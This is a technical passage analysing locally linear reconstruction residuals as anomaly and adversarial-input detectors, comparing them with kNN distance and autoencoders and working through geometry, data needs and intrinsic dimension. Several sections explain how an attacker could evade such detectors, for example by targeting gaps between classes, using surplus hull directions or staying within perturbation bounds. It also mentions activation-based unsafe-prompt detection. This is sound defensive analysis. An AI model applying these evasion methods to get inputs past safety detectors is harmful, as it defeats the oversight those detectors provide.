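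Subtracting the median of the neighbours' errors corrects for the typical size of the error but not for its spread. Goodge and colleagues found that errors vary more where the neighbours' errors are larger, so a normal input in such a region can still have an error well above the median. Dividing the difference by the spread of the neighbours' errors would help, although ten neighbours are enough to estimate that spread only roughly.

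The method also depends heavily on clean reference data. With nine normal digits, mixing 0.5% anomalies into the training set cut the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.684, and 1% cut it to 0.524, which is close to chance. Using 500 neighbours instead of 10 raised these AUROCs to 0.814 and 0.689. More neighbours wouldn't protect the locally linear residual in the same way. If the reference set contains one copy of an attack, a weight of one on that copy reconstructs every exact repeat perfectly, however many other neighbours there are.

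Chen and colleagues use a coarser correction. They divide safe activations into clusters and can rescale the scores separately in each one. This helps because unsafe inputs tend to fall into a few of the safe clusters. But fitting the rescaling requires a small labelled set that includes unsafe examples, so the detector no longer relies on clean data alone.

### Four scores on one picture

Suppose three numbers describe small changes to a photograph of a head: how far the head has turned, how bright the lamp is, and how much speckle there is. The store holds three pictures, at (−1, 0.1, 0), (0, −0.2, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). The head turns between these pictures and the brightness varies slightly, but none has any speckle. Three new pictures each lie 3 units from the average of the stored ones, in different directions. The table gives their scores with K = 3, no regulariser and no normalisation.

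| New picture | Average kNN distance | Residual | Local PCA residual, d = 1 | Autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned further, (3, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Brighter lamp, (0, 3, 0) | 3.11 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Speckle, (0, 0, 3) | 3.11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The kNN distance barely distinguishes the three. If p is the point of the affine hull closest to x, the line from x to p is perpendicular to the hull, so Pythagoras's theorem gives, for every neighbour ηⱼ,

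|x − ηⱼ|² = r(x)² + |p − ηⱼ|².

The kNN distance combines displacement along the manifold with displacement normal to it. The residual r(x) keeps only the displacement perpendicular to the hull, so it isolates the normal part to the extent that the hull follows the manifold.

Ahmadian and colleagues show a weakness of the kNN distance with two test points equally far from their nearest neighbour. One lies further along a curve of normal data and the other lies off to the side, but both get the same kNN distance. They say the kNN distance could work well if the normal points were much closer together. In the formula, storing more closely spaced points shrinks |p − ηⱼ|, so the kNN distance approaches the residual.

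Ahmadian and colleagues' own score finds the stored point nearest the input and measures how much each feature varies among that point's neighbours. It gives more weight to differences in features that vary little there. It also corrects for how unusual the input is relative to the data as a whole. On scans of lymph nodes, where the anomalies were tumour tissue, its AUROC was 0.802, against 0.622 for the kNN distance. On photographs of food the gap was much smaller, 0.664 against 0.633. These results support using local directions, but they are only indirect evidence about the residual, which was not tested. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the test data, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

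The residual does not detect the brighter lamp because large weights (about 5.3, −9.7 and 5.3) magnify the slight flicker among the stored pictures. A regulariser of 0.001 × Tr(G) raises the residual to 0.98, and one with Δ = 0.1 raises it to 1.85. The local PCA residual is 3 with d = 1 but would be 0 with d = 2, so this score depends on a good estimate of d.

An autoencoder's error depends on what it has learned. The table assumes one that rebuilds every input as a point on the line between (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and never goes beyond the ends. It therefore rebuilds the turned head as (1, 0, 0), with an error of 2. An autoencoder that continued the line would have an error of zero. (The errors here are distances, so they are comparable with the other columns.)

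*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) lists a kNN variant that resembles the residual even more closely. It scores an input by the length of the average vector from the input to its neighbours, which equals the reconstruction error with every weight fixed at 1/K. This variant gives all three new pictures a score of exactly 3, so to isolate the normal part, the weights must be fitted to the input as well as sum to one.

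The residual ignores displacement along the hull, such as a head turning further. This is an advantage if the turn is harmless, since the kNN distance would raise a false alarm. But if the model fails on unfamiliar poses, the residual will miss inputs that should be flagged.

### Early uses of neighbour reconstruction

Kang and Cho proposed locally linear reconstruction for novelty detection in 2008. Their hybrid novelty score, which they applied in 2009 to recognising computer users by their typing rhythm, combines an input's distance to its neighbours with its distance to their convex hull, so it also depends on whether the input lies among its neighbours or outside them. The distance to the convex hull is the residual with non-negative weights. For the turned head it is 2.00 instead of zero, and for the brighter lamp it is 2.90. But it is zero for any input inside the hull, even if the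 neighbours are far apart, so only the distance to the neighbours can show that such an input is unusual.

Reconstruction from neighbours has also been used to find anomalies in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at every pixel, so that each pixel is a point with one coordinate per wavelength. In *Collaborative representation for hyperspectral anomaly detection*, Li and Du (2015) approximate each pixel by a weighted sum of the pixels around it, assuming that this works for background pixels but not for anomalies. As in LLE, the weights sum to one and a regulariser penalises large ones, but here the penalty on each weight depends on distance. They report that the method can outperform the classic Reed-Xiaoli detector, which measures how far a pixel lies from the background's average, relative to the background's variation.

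This is very close to the locally linear residual, but the neighbours are the pixels around the tested one in the same image, rather than the most similar examples in a clean store. Li and Du consider it a major advantage that their method can still model the background when some of these neighbours are anomalous. *Locality-constrained anomaly detection for hyperspectral imagery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) instead uses a local linear representation to remove anomalous pixels from the background before running the Reed-Xiaoli detector. The local version of that detector also skips an inner window around the tested pixel, since an object that covers several pixels would otherwise count as part of its own background. This has much the same effect as leaving a reference point out of its own neighbourhood.

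*Hyperspectral Image Processing Using Locally Linear Embedding* detects anomalies from the LLE embedding, which discards the residual. It groups similar pixels, maps a representative of each group with LLE, and turns the map coordinates into colours so that unusual pixels stand out.

### Computing cost and storage

Finding the neighbours takes most of the computation. An exhaustive search compares the input with all n stored points, which takes about n × D multiplications. For a million activations with 4,096 coordinates each, that is about 4 billion per input. With K = 20, building the Gram matrix takes about K² × D, or 1.6 million, and solving the 20 × 20 system takes only a few thousand more. Saul and Roweis give a higher estimate for computing the weights, proportional to D × K³ for each point, but even that is 33 million, less than 1% of the search.

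Keeping the whole store also takes space. At four bytes per number, a million such activations take up 16 gigabytes, and a million ImageNet photographs with D = 150,528 take up about 600. A million sparse feature vectors take up only about 0.8 gigabytes if each has 100 nonzero values out of 16,384 and only those values and their positions are stored. Subtracting the neighbours' typical residual adds just one number per stored point, but computing those numbers requires a million searches in advance.

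Finding neighbours is faster in a space with fewer dimensions. Goodge and colleagues search among 20-number codes for the handwritten digits. With one digit treated as normal, scoring took about a second and training took 88. Saul and Roweis also recommend tree structures, which can find the neighbours of all N points in time proportional to N log N instead of N² when the data lie close to a thin manifold.

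Approximate search is another option, but it sometimes misses a true neighbour and returns a more distant point. This substitution can only increase the kNN distance, but it can raise or lower the residual because it changes the direction of the hull. The threshold should therefore come from held-out inputs that went through the same approximate search.

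## How far off the manifold an input must be before the residual shows it

Suppose adding speckle to a photograph moves it a distance δ off the manifold. In the best case, its residual is close to δ. But untouched photographs also have residuals, so the shift is hard to detect when δ is small compared with them.

### The right-angle argument

Let x be the altered photograph and p the point of the manifold nearest to it. The line from p to x is perpendicular to every tangent direction at p. If it leaned towards one of them, a small step along the manifold in that direction would reach a point closer to x than p is. In symbols, let γ(t) be any smooth path along the manifold with γ(0) = p. The derivative of |x − γ(t)|² at t = 0 is −2(x − p) · γ′(0), which must be zero because the distance is smallest at p.

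The tangent plane at p is the d-dimensional plane that touches the manifold there. Since x − p is perpendicular to it, x is exactly as far from the plane as from the manifold. When the store is dense, the neighbours of x lie close to p and their affine hull nearly coincides with this plane, so the residual is nearly δ. A rough match is enough, since tilting the plane about p by 10 degrees lowers its distance from x by at most 1.5%, and tilting it by 30 degrees lowers it by at most 13%.

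The argument fails at an edge, where the manifold ends in one of the directions. If the pictures of the turning head stop at 90 degrees, the nearest one to a head at 100 degrees is the last one. The line between them runs mostly along the direction of turning, so the residual excludes most of its length.

A point can also have several nearest points on the manifold, as the centre of a circle does. Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, work with the reach, τ, which is the largest distance within which every outside point has only one. A circle's reach is its radius R, and a surface that doubles back and almost touches itself has a much smaller one. For a point x at a distance δ inside a circle, the squared distance to a stored point η on the circle is

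|x − η|² = δ² + (1 − δ/R)|p − η|².

The stored points nearest to x are therefore also the ones nearest to p, as the argument requires. But as δ approaches R, the second term shrinks and all the stored points become about equally close to x.

Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images, can also give the direction perpendicular to the manifold. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove that as the noise level goes to zero, an ideal model's correction to a point close enough to the manifold aligns with the direction to the nearest point on the manifold. Counting the independent directions of these corrections gives D − d, and so an estimate of d.

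### The residual of an ordinary input

A clean input on the manifold has δ = 0, but its residual is usually above zero because the manifold bends between its neighbours. On a circle of radius R, a stored point at straight-line distance h from x lies h²/(2R) off the tangent line at x. If x has one such neighbour on each side, the line through them misses x by the same amount, so

r(x) = h²/(2R).

This explains the figure of 0.134 for the circle of radius 1 with stored points 1 apart. An input on the circle halfway between two neighboring points is 0.518 from each, and 0.518²/2 = 0.134.

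A short enough stretch of any smooth curve is close to an arc of a circle, and the curvature there is one over the circle's radius. A manifold has many curvatures at each point. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, count d(D − d) of them, which comes to 61,040 for a CIFAR-10 image with D = 3,072 pixel values and d = 20. Aamari and Levrard give a bound that covers them all. If x and y are both on the manifold, the part of y − x perpendicular to the tangent plane at x has length at most |y − x|²/(2τ). So if x lies among its neighbours, in the sense that non-negative weights can cancel the tangent parts of their offsets from x, the residual is at most h²/(2τ), where h is the distance from x to its furthest neighbour.

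Saul and Roweis call a manifold well sampled when each point has on the order of 2d neighbours on a roughly flat patch. By Wendel's theorem, 2d neighbours surround x exactly half the time if they lie in random directions, each as likely as its opposite. For d = 20, that means 40 neighbours. When the neighbours don't surround x, the reconstruction needs negative weights, which can magnify the curvature error. This happens most at the edges of the data, where, as Saul and Roweis point out, the neighbours are also further away.

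Wu and Wu give the actual size of the error for points on the manifold. They use every stored point within a radius ε instead of a fixed K, and prove that the LLE weights reproduce any smooth function on the manifold with an error proportional to ε². Applying this to each pixel coordinate gives the residual. For evenly spread data on a d-dimensional sphere of radius R, with a suitable regulariser, their formula works out to

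r(x) ≈ d/(d + 2) × ε²/(2R).

The first factor is the neighbours' average squared distance as a fraction of ε². It rises from 1/3 for a curve (d = 1) to 0.91 for d = 20, because when d is large almost all the neighbours lie close to the edge of the neighbourhood.

A suitable regulariser matters because the neighbours spread over about ε in tangent directions but only about ε²/R in the directions in which the surface bends. The regulariser that Wu and Wu recommend falls between these two scales, so it hardly affects the tangent directions but prevents the reconstruction from relying on the slight spread in the bending directions. A much smaller regulariser would lower the residuals of ordinary inputs, but also those of inputs pushed off the manifold in a bending direction.

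Measurement noise raises the floor further. Noise with a standard deviation of s in every pixel moves an image by about s√D, nearly all of it in directions normal to the manifold. For a 28 × 28 image with brightness from 0 to 1, s = 0.01 gives 0.28. The neighbours are noisy too, which multiplies this by √(1 + Σⱼ wⱼ²). With ten equal weights, the distance becomes 0.29.

Suppose the surface bends with a radius of 10 and the neighbours are 2 away. Curvature then contributes 4/20 = 0.2. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the two errors are nearly perpendicular, so together they give √(0.2² + 0.29²) = 0.35. Pushing the input 0.1 off the manifold in yet another direction raises the residual only to 0.37, while pushing it by 1 raises it to 1.06. (A push towards the inside of the bend is harder to see, since it starts by cancelling the curvature error.)

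Whether a rise from 0.35 to 0.37 is detectable depends on how much the floor varies between inputs. Noise of a fixed strength has nearly the same total length for every input, because it is the sum of hundreds of small independent changes. But curvature and spacing can vary a lot across the manifold, so in practice the displacement has to be clearly larger than the floor.

Shrinking the neighbourhood only partly solves the problem. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes describe the curvature error as a bias that remains however many points one collects from the same region, so reducing it requires a smaller region. But noise tilts the fitted plane more in a smaller region, by an angle of roughly the noise level divided by h. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) bounds this tilt for local PCA as the neighbourhood size varies, and introduces a "geometric uncertainty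 principle" for the limit that noise and curvature impose together.

### How much data it takes to lower the floor

Halving the spacing h between stored points on a d-dimensional manifold takes 2^d times as many points, so h is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of stored points. The curvature error is proportional to h², and therefore to n^(−2/d). Halving that error takes 2^(d/2) times as much data, which is twice as much for d = 2, 32 times for d = 10 and 1,024 times for d = 20. When d = 20, doubling the number of stored points lowers the curvature error by only 7%.

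No method can avoid this without further assumptions. Aamari and Levrard prove that if the surface is known only to have two derivatives and a minimum reach, the worst-case error of any estimate of the manifold shrinks no faster than n^(−2/d). If the surface has k well-behaved derivatives, the best rate is n^(−k/d), which they achieve, up to a logarithmic factor, by fitting curved patches. With k = 4 and d = 20, halving the error would then take 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times, but a residual based on flat patches keeps the slower rate.

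The number of pixels does not appear in these rates. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* reports a similar pattern for image classifiers. Its experiments used images from a generator with an adjustable number of free inputs, which sets an upper limit on d. Raising this number from 16 to 128 increased the number of training images needed for a given accuracy, while resizing the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference.

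More data also can't remove the noise in the input being tested. Even if we knew the manifold exactly, a noisy photograph would still be about s√D away from it.

### The dimension of real images

The requirement therefore depends very strongly on d. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* estimates d from the distances between each image and its nearest 3 to 20 neighbours. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) also uses the angles between neighbours, and compares both the distances and the angles with those in simulated data of known dimension. FLIPD, the method in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), instead uses a diffusion model and measures how quickly the probability the model assigns to an image changes with the noise level.

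The last column of the table is 2^(d/2). The ranges for Huang and colleagues include estimates from an older estimator that they ran on the same images.

| Images | Source | Estimated d | Extra data to halve the curvature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* | 7–13 | 11 to 91 times |
| CIFAR-10 | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* | 13–26 | 91 to 8,200 times |
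| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* | 22–37 | 2,000 to 370,000 times |
| ImageNet | *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* | 26–43 | 8,200 to 3 million times |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | Huang and colleagues | 12–20 | 64 to 1,000 times |
| CIFAR-10, birds and cats | Huang and colleagues | 16–34 | 260 to 130,000 times |
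| ImageNet, koalas and butterflies | Huang and colleagues | 21–59 | 1,400 to 760 million times |
| MNIST | Kamkari and colleagues | about 130 | 4 × 10^19 times |

Even how the images are prepared can change the estimates. When Huang and colleagues normalised the contrast of the koala photographs, one estimate rose from 25 to 72 and another from 45 to 70.

Both the low and the high figures are open to doubt. The neighbour-based estimator in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* passed a test on dog pictures generated from ten free inputs, but ten is an easy case because such estimators underestimate more as d grows. Kamkari and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data of known dimension. On a 90-dimensional Gaussian cloud, local PCA was off by 22 on average and FLIPD by 0.5. But on a mixture of clouds with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, local PCA was almost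 exact and FLIPD was off by 14. For images, FLIPD's estimates also depend on the type of network inside the diffusion model, though the true dimension does not. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, add that the original proof of FLIPD's correctness covered only flat manifolds.

The neighbour-based figures are probably more useful for planning a store, even if they are too low. Doubling the store brings the k-th neighbour to about where the (k/2)-th neighbour was before, and these estimators measure how far apart the two are. Directions in which images vary by much less than h have little effect on this spacing. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a thin doughnut, whose surface is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. As the store grows and h shrinks, more of these directions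 begin to affect the spacing, so each halving of the error may require a larger increase in the store than the one before.

When d = 20, even the nearest neighbours aren't very near. If n random points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius L, the one nearest to the centre is typically about L × n^(−1/d) away. For 50,000 points, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, this distance is 0.0045L when d = 2 but 0.58L when d = 20. When neighbours are more than half the data set's radius away, h²/(2R) is only a rough guide, and the neighbours may not lie on a flat patch. Huang and colleagues attribute the underestimates of d to the same problem, since neighbourhoods in high dimensions span a sizeable fraction of the data's extent.

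### What the theorems guarantee

Aamari and Levrard prove a guarantee for a quantity closely related to the residual. They place a small patch at each stored point, which in the simplest version is a piece of the local PCA plane, and use the union of the patches as an estimate of the manifold. With high probability, every point of the manifold is within a distance ε of the estimate, and every point of the estimate is within ε of the manifold, where ε is a constant times the larger of (log n/n)^(2/d) and the noise level. A detector that measured an input's distance to the nearest patch would therefore be within ε of its true distance to the manifold, whether the input is on the manifold or off it.

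This doesn't carry over directly to LLE, because the patches are bounded and the affine hull is not. An input can be close to the hull but far from every patch.

The guarantee also requires the store to be dense enough that h is at most an eighth of the reach. For a 20-dimensional sphere, that takes more than 8^20, or about 10^18, points. Real images may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't cover a store that fails this condition.

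Estimating the tangent plane reliably requires a lower bound on the reach. Aamari and Levrard prove that if the surface may pass arbitrarily close to itself, then for every method and every sample size n, there is a surface on which the expected error in the tangent plane is at least 1/2, where 1 is a right angle. The stored points alone aren't enough to determine which of two nearly touching sheets is the relevant one.

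Wu and Wu analyse LLE itself, but only for noise-free points on a manifold without edges. Their theorems explain why residuals are small for ordinary inputs when the store is dense, but inputs off the manifold still require the right-angle argument. According to *Towards Spectral Convergence of Locally Linear Embedding on Manifolds with Boundary* (2025), LLE was justified theoretically for manifolds with edges in 2023.

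For a real collection of images, measuring the floor is better than deriving it, because the residuals of held-out clean inputs include the effects of curvature, noise and any other source of error. Repeating the measurement with a quarter, half and all of the store shows whether more data would help. If each doubling lowers the typical residual by 7%, the decrease matches what the formula predicts for curvature with d = 20. If the residual hardly falls, either noise dominates or d is much higher.

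### How much a small perturbation can add

Adversarial images usually come with a limit on how much the attacker may change them, which also limits how much the residual can rise. Let H be the affine hull of a fixed set of neighbours and q the point of H closest to x. If the attacker adds e to x, then q is still in H, so

r(x + e) ≤ |x + e − q| ≤ r(x) + |e|.

Swapping the roles of x and x + e shows that the residual can't fall by more than |e| either. The proof only requires the residual to be a distance to a fixed set, so it also works for the convex hull and for a fixed local PCA plane. With a regulariser that scales with the trace of G, the residual can sometimes grow slightly faster than the input moves.

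If no pixel value may change by more than b, then |e| is at most b√D. For 28 × 28 handwritten digits, a common limit is b = 0.3, which allows |e| to reach 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. For the 32 × 32 colour images in CIFAR-10, the usual limit is b = 8/255, which allows |e| to reach 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, about a fifth as much.

A detector that works on the digits may therefore fail on the photographs. Suppose clean residuals run from 4 to 8 in both collections. An attack that uses the whole budget in a new normal direction raises a digit's residual from 4 to √(4² + 8.4²) = 9.3, above that of every clean digit. The same attack raises a photograph's residual from 4 to only √(4² + 1.74²) = 4.4. Even the maximum the bound allows, 5.74, is well inside the clean range. Assuming equal clean ranges also favors the detector, because the photographs have a higher estimated d and so probably a higher floor relative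 to their budget.

The bound makes it possible to rule out a detector before running any attack. If the neighbours stay fixed, a change of length 1.74 can push a photograph's residual over the threshold only if its clean residual was already within 1.74 of it. If only 12% of held-out clean photographs have residuals that high, the detector can catch at most about 12% of such attacks on similar photographs.

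These distances are measured in the space where the detector works. If the detector uses a network's activations, |e| is the size of the change in those activations, and the network may amplify a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the activations.

The bound can also fail when a small step changes the set of neighbours, as in the earlier example with K = 2, where the residual jumped between 0.71 and 1. This happens easily when d is high. For d = 20, the 21st neighbour is typically only about 0.2% further away than the 20th, so a slight change to the image can swap them.

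Without a regulariser, the residual can't exceed the distance to the nearest stored point, even after a switch of neighbours, and that distance grows by at most |e|. The average kNN distance never jumps, because one stored point replaces another among the neighbours only when the two are equally far from the input.

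## Off-manifold inputs that are reconstructed well

Most of the affine hull of an input's neighbours is far from the manifold, but any input in the hull has a residual of zero. An off-manifold input can therefore be reconstructed perfectly when the hull spans a gap between stored examples, when it extends past the edge of the data, or when there are so many neighbours that it fills most of the space.

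### Interpolation across a gap

If two stored points lie on a circle of radius 1, at 10 degrees either side of zero, equal weights reconstruct their midpoint, (0.985, 0), exactly. The midpoint is only 0.015 from the circle, so its zero residual does little harm. If the stored points are instead 60 degrees either side of zero, the midpoint is (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the circle but still has zero residual. A clean input at (1, 0), on the circle between the same two neighbours, has a residual of 0.5, so the detector wrongly ranks it as more anomalous than the midpoint.

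The usual restrictions on the weights don't help. Requiring non-negative weights changes nothing, because both are already 0.5. The regulariser pulls the weights towards equality, but they are already equal. Here G = [[0.75, −0.75], [−0.75, 0.75]], and adding the same positive number to both diagonal entries leaves the weights at 0.5. Two points alone can't determine whether the data follow the arc through (1, 0) or a straight line through (0.5, 0), and the method assumes the line.

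*Manifold based local classifiers* deliberately uses the hull to fill holes between sparse samples, but bridging gaps can also cause classification errors. The nearest feature line classifier draws a line through every pair of examples in a class and assigns an input to the class with the closest line. Han, Han and Yang (2011), in *A novel classifier based on shortest feature line segment*, describe two resulting problems, "interpolation inaccuracy" between the examples and "extrapolation inaccuracy" beyond them. *Avoiding the interpolation inaccuracy in nearest feature line classifier* (2013) attributes interpolation inaccuracy to lines through samples that are far apart.

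According to Han and colleagues, several earlier methods fixed only the extrapolation problem. One that fixed both problems discards any segment that passes through another class's region, but a detector can't do this because it has no labelled examples of what lies in the gap. Their own classifier keeps a segment only if the input lies inside or on the ball that has the segment as its diameter, then picks the class with the shortest such segment. The length of that segment could also be used as an anomaly score, though they tested the method only for classification. The length is 0.35 for the midpoint of the narrow gap and 1.73 for the midpoint of the wide one.

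The gap can also lie between two classes. Suppose one class has stored examples at (−5, −1), (−5, 0) and (−5, 1), the other has them at (5, −1), (5, 0) and (5, 1), and K = 2. The nearest neighbours of (0, 0) are (−5, 0) and (5, 0), which reconstruct it exactly, although it is 5 units from both classes. Once the query moves more than 0.05 to the right, both neighbours come from the right-hand class and the residual jumps to about 4.95. A random input would rarely land in a strip 0.1 wide, but an attacker who knows the stored examples can aim for it. Rare classes are more exposed, because if a class has only five stored examples and K = 20, at least fifteen neighbours must come from other classes.

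Saul and Roweis recommend linking each stored point to its neighbours and treating unconnected groups as separate manifolds. A detector could use this to handle gaps between classes, by reconstructing the input within each group and keeping the smallest residual, which is 5 for the query at (0, 0). This wouldn't help with the gap in the circle if the stored points are connected around the rest of the circle.

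When d is high, there are gaps everywhere between the stored points. For example, if the stored points are 50,000 random points on a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, two of them typically lie roughly at right angles as seen from the centre. The average of two points exactly at right angles is 0.29 inside the sphere and 0.71 from each of them, and only about six other stored points are closer to it. With K = 20, both points are therefore among its neighbours, and the residual is zero without a regulariser.

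The kNN distance doesn't detect the double exposure either. The double exposure is about 0.75 from its 20th nearest stored point, compared with 0.82 for a typical clean input, because averaging moves it towards the centre of the data, closer to most stored points.

### Extrapolation past an edge

Suppose the stored points lie along a line and the last two are at 0.9 and 1.0. A query at 5 is 4 units beyond the last point, but weights of −40 and 41 reconstruct it with zero residual, since 41 × 1.0 − 40 × 0.9 = 5.

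Both restrictions on the weights keep the residual large here. With non-negative weights, the reconstruction can't exceed 1.0, so the residual is 4. The differences between the query and its neighbours are 4.1 and 4.0, so Tr(G) is 32.81. Saul and Roweis's setting of Δ = 0.1 adds 0.164 to the diagonal, which shrinks the weights to −0.70 and 1.70. The reconstruction is then 1.07 and the residual is 3.93. Adding 0.001 × Tr(G) to the diagonal instead gives weights of −4.86 and 5.86 and a residual of 3.51.

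The regulariser works well in this example because the neighbours are close together, so extrapolating far past them takes huge weights. If the last two stored points are at 0 and 1, weights of −4 and 5 reach the same query. The residual is then 1.31 with Δ = 0.1 and 0.34 with 0.001 × Tr(G), while non-negative weights still give 4. The regulariser is therefore least effective where the stored examples are sparse.

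Extrapolation can reconstruct a distant query well only if the stored data have an edge. Suppose the stored points go all the way round a circle, at ±10 degrees, ±30 degrees and so on. A query that moves outward along the line through the first two points soon has different neighbours. At (0.985, 5), its neighbours are the points at 70 and 90 degrees, and its residual is 4.1. But real data have many edges, since heads turn only so far and lamps get only so bright. In many dimensions, most of the data can be near an edge. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, 88% of the volume lies within a tenth of the radius from the surface.

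Non-negative weights raise the residuals of clean inputs that lie outside the convex hull of their neighbours. A clean input at 1.1, just past the last example at 1, gets a residual of 0.1 instead of zero. Surrounding an input on a d-dimensional manifold takes at least d + 1 neighbours, so with d = 20 and K = 20, almost every clean input lies outside the hull and its residual includes some distance along the manifold.

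Using the convex hull of the whole store instead of K neighbours doesn't remove the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that in two or more dimensions, the convex hull of any finite sample can miss nearly all of the normal data. For example, if nearly all the data lie exactly on the rim of a disc, the sample's hull is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners.

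### Too many neighbours for the space

K points span at most K − 1 independent directions. If an input moves off the manifold in a random direction, the points' affine hull reproduces on average (K − 1)/D of the squared length of the displacement. For K = 50 and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is a negligible 1.6%. For a network feature vector with D = 64, it is 77%, and the residual is only about 0.48 times the displacement. Once K exceeds D, the residual is zero, so a detector that compresses images to 20 numbers to speed up its search can use at most 20 neighbours.

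Vincent and Bengio warned that with enough neighbours, the hull used by their classifier contains every possible pattern, "including nonsensical ones". The trouble starts well before that point, because small, noisy differences between neighbours add directions that the classifier treats as real variation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, where D = 784, their basic version performed poorly at large K, even though the test went only up to about 120 neighbours. Restricting the reconstruction to the convex hull largely avoided the problem, as did a sufficiently strong penalty on moving away from the neighbours' average. They also suggested keeping only the directions in which the neighbours vary most, but had no time to try it.

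That third suggestion is the rank limit described earlier. The table shows its effect for K = 50 and D = 64 when the data vary equally in d = 20 directions. The third column is the typical residual caused by a random displacement of length δ. The last column is the residual caused by the tangent directions that the limit omits, for a clean input at a distance t along the manifold from the neighbours' average.

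| Directions kept | Squared displacement absorbed | Residual from the displacement | Added residual of a clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.92δ | 0.71t |
| 20 (correct) | 31% | 0.83δ | 0 |
| 40 | 63% | 0.61δ | 0 |
| 49 (no limit) | 77% | 0.48δ | 0 |

Keeping too few directions causes false alarms. If t = 2, the missing directions alone give an ordinary input a residual of 1.4, more than a displacement of 1 would add. Keeping too many can let off-manifold inputs go undetected. The 20 surplus directions absorb only part of a random displacement, but an attacker who knows the store can put the whole displacement into them, where it adds nothing to the residual.

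A loss that affected every input equally would do little harm, because the noise in clean inputs would shrink by the same share and the threshold would fall too. However, the residual also varies more when fewer directions are left. If independent Gaussian noise of equal strength affects every coordinate, the squared residual of a clean input typically varies by about 37% with 15 directions left and by 21% with 44. The larger variation with 15 directions makes a moderate displacement harder to distinguish from noise.

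Chen and colleagues also found they had to limit the rank when they adapted a sparse autoencoder to clusters of safe prompts. Without the limit, the adapted versions reconstructed held-out safe data worse than the original did. Too much freedom lowers the hull's error instead, probably because the hull is fitted afresh to each input, whereas the adapted networks overfitted their training examples.

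### The same failures in autoencoders

Autoencoders also reconstruct some abnormal inputs well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this first for principal component analysis, which replaces each input with the nearest point on one plane fitted to all the data. Every point on this plane is its own reconstruction, so it has zero error. The plane extends without limit and therefore contains points arbitrarily far from every normal example. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum uses the same plane. The proof also applies to the affine hull of a fixed set of neighbours, though the hull has to be recomputed when the neighbours change.

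Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Many use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no more units that switch on or off, so the network continues in a straight line. In two-dimensional examples, Bouman and Heskes found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than for many normal points. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated less but still produced low errors between two clusters.

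They then trained an autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. Decoding a pair of numbers from outside the region occupied by the training images produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, an image that blended the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61.

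These ratios make the failure look larger than it probably is for natural anomalies. Two numbers can't describe a real handwritten digit closely, so every real digit has a sizeable error, while the decoder drew the anomalies and can therefore reproduce them closely. Still, a detector that used this error would accept both images. The low errors also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point, and in some runs they disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One low-error region at the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal, so extrapolation is sometimes the right behaviour.

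In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) use flat subspaces to explain the gaps between classes. Near each kind of normal data, the manifold is roughly a flat subspace. The smallest subspace that contains all of these subspaces is their "join", and a linear model that reconstructs all the normal data also reconstructs everything in the join. The hull of neighbours from two classes has the same effect locally. In their experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, a 1 had a small error and an 8 had a large one. The error for the 1 was presumably small because strokes from the normal digits can be combined into something like it.

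Their remedy, "push and pull", adds known disturbances to normal images and trains the network to produce output close to the clean image and far from the disturbed one. Yamaç and colleagues reproduced Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder, which had an AUROC of 0.866. Increasing the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893, and push and pull raised it only to 0.897. The best version reached 0.929, but it also used a second autoencoder trained on the codes of the first, along with masking and a sparsity penalty. They say the guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a network with too little capacity keeps only what all the normal classes share, so clean inputs get large errors, as they do when a local plane has too few dimensions.

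Anomalies can be reconstructed well even when no attacker designed them. In the same work, a variational autoencoder, a type that also learns a probability distribution over its codes, reconstructed strongly blurred photographs better than sharp ones. The difference was 9.4 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error almost nine times smaller. Its average AUROC over seven blur settings was 0.133, far worse than chance. Locally linear reconstruction may have a similar weakness, because averaging several photographs also removes fine detail.

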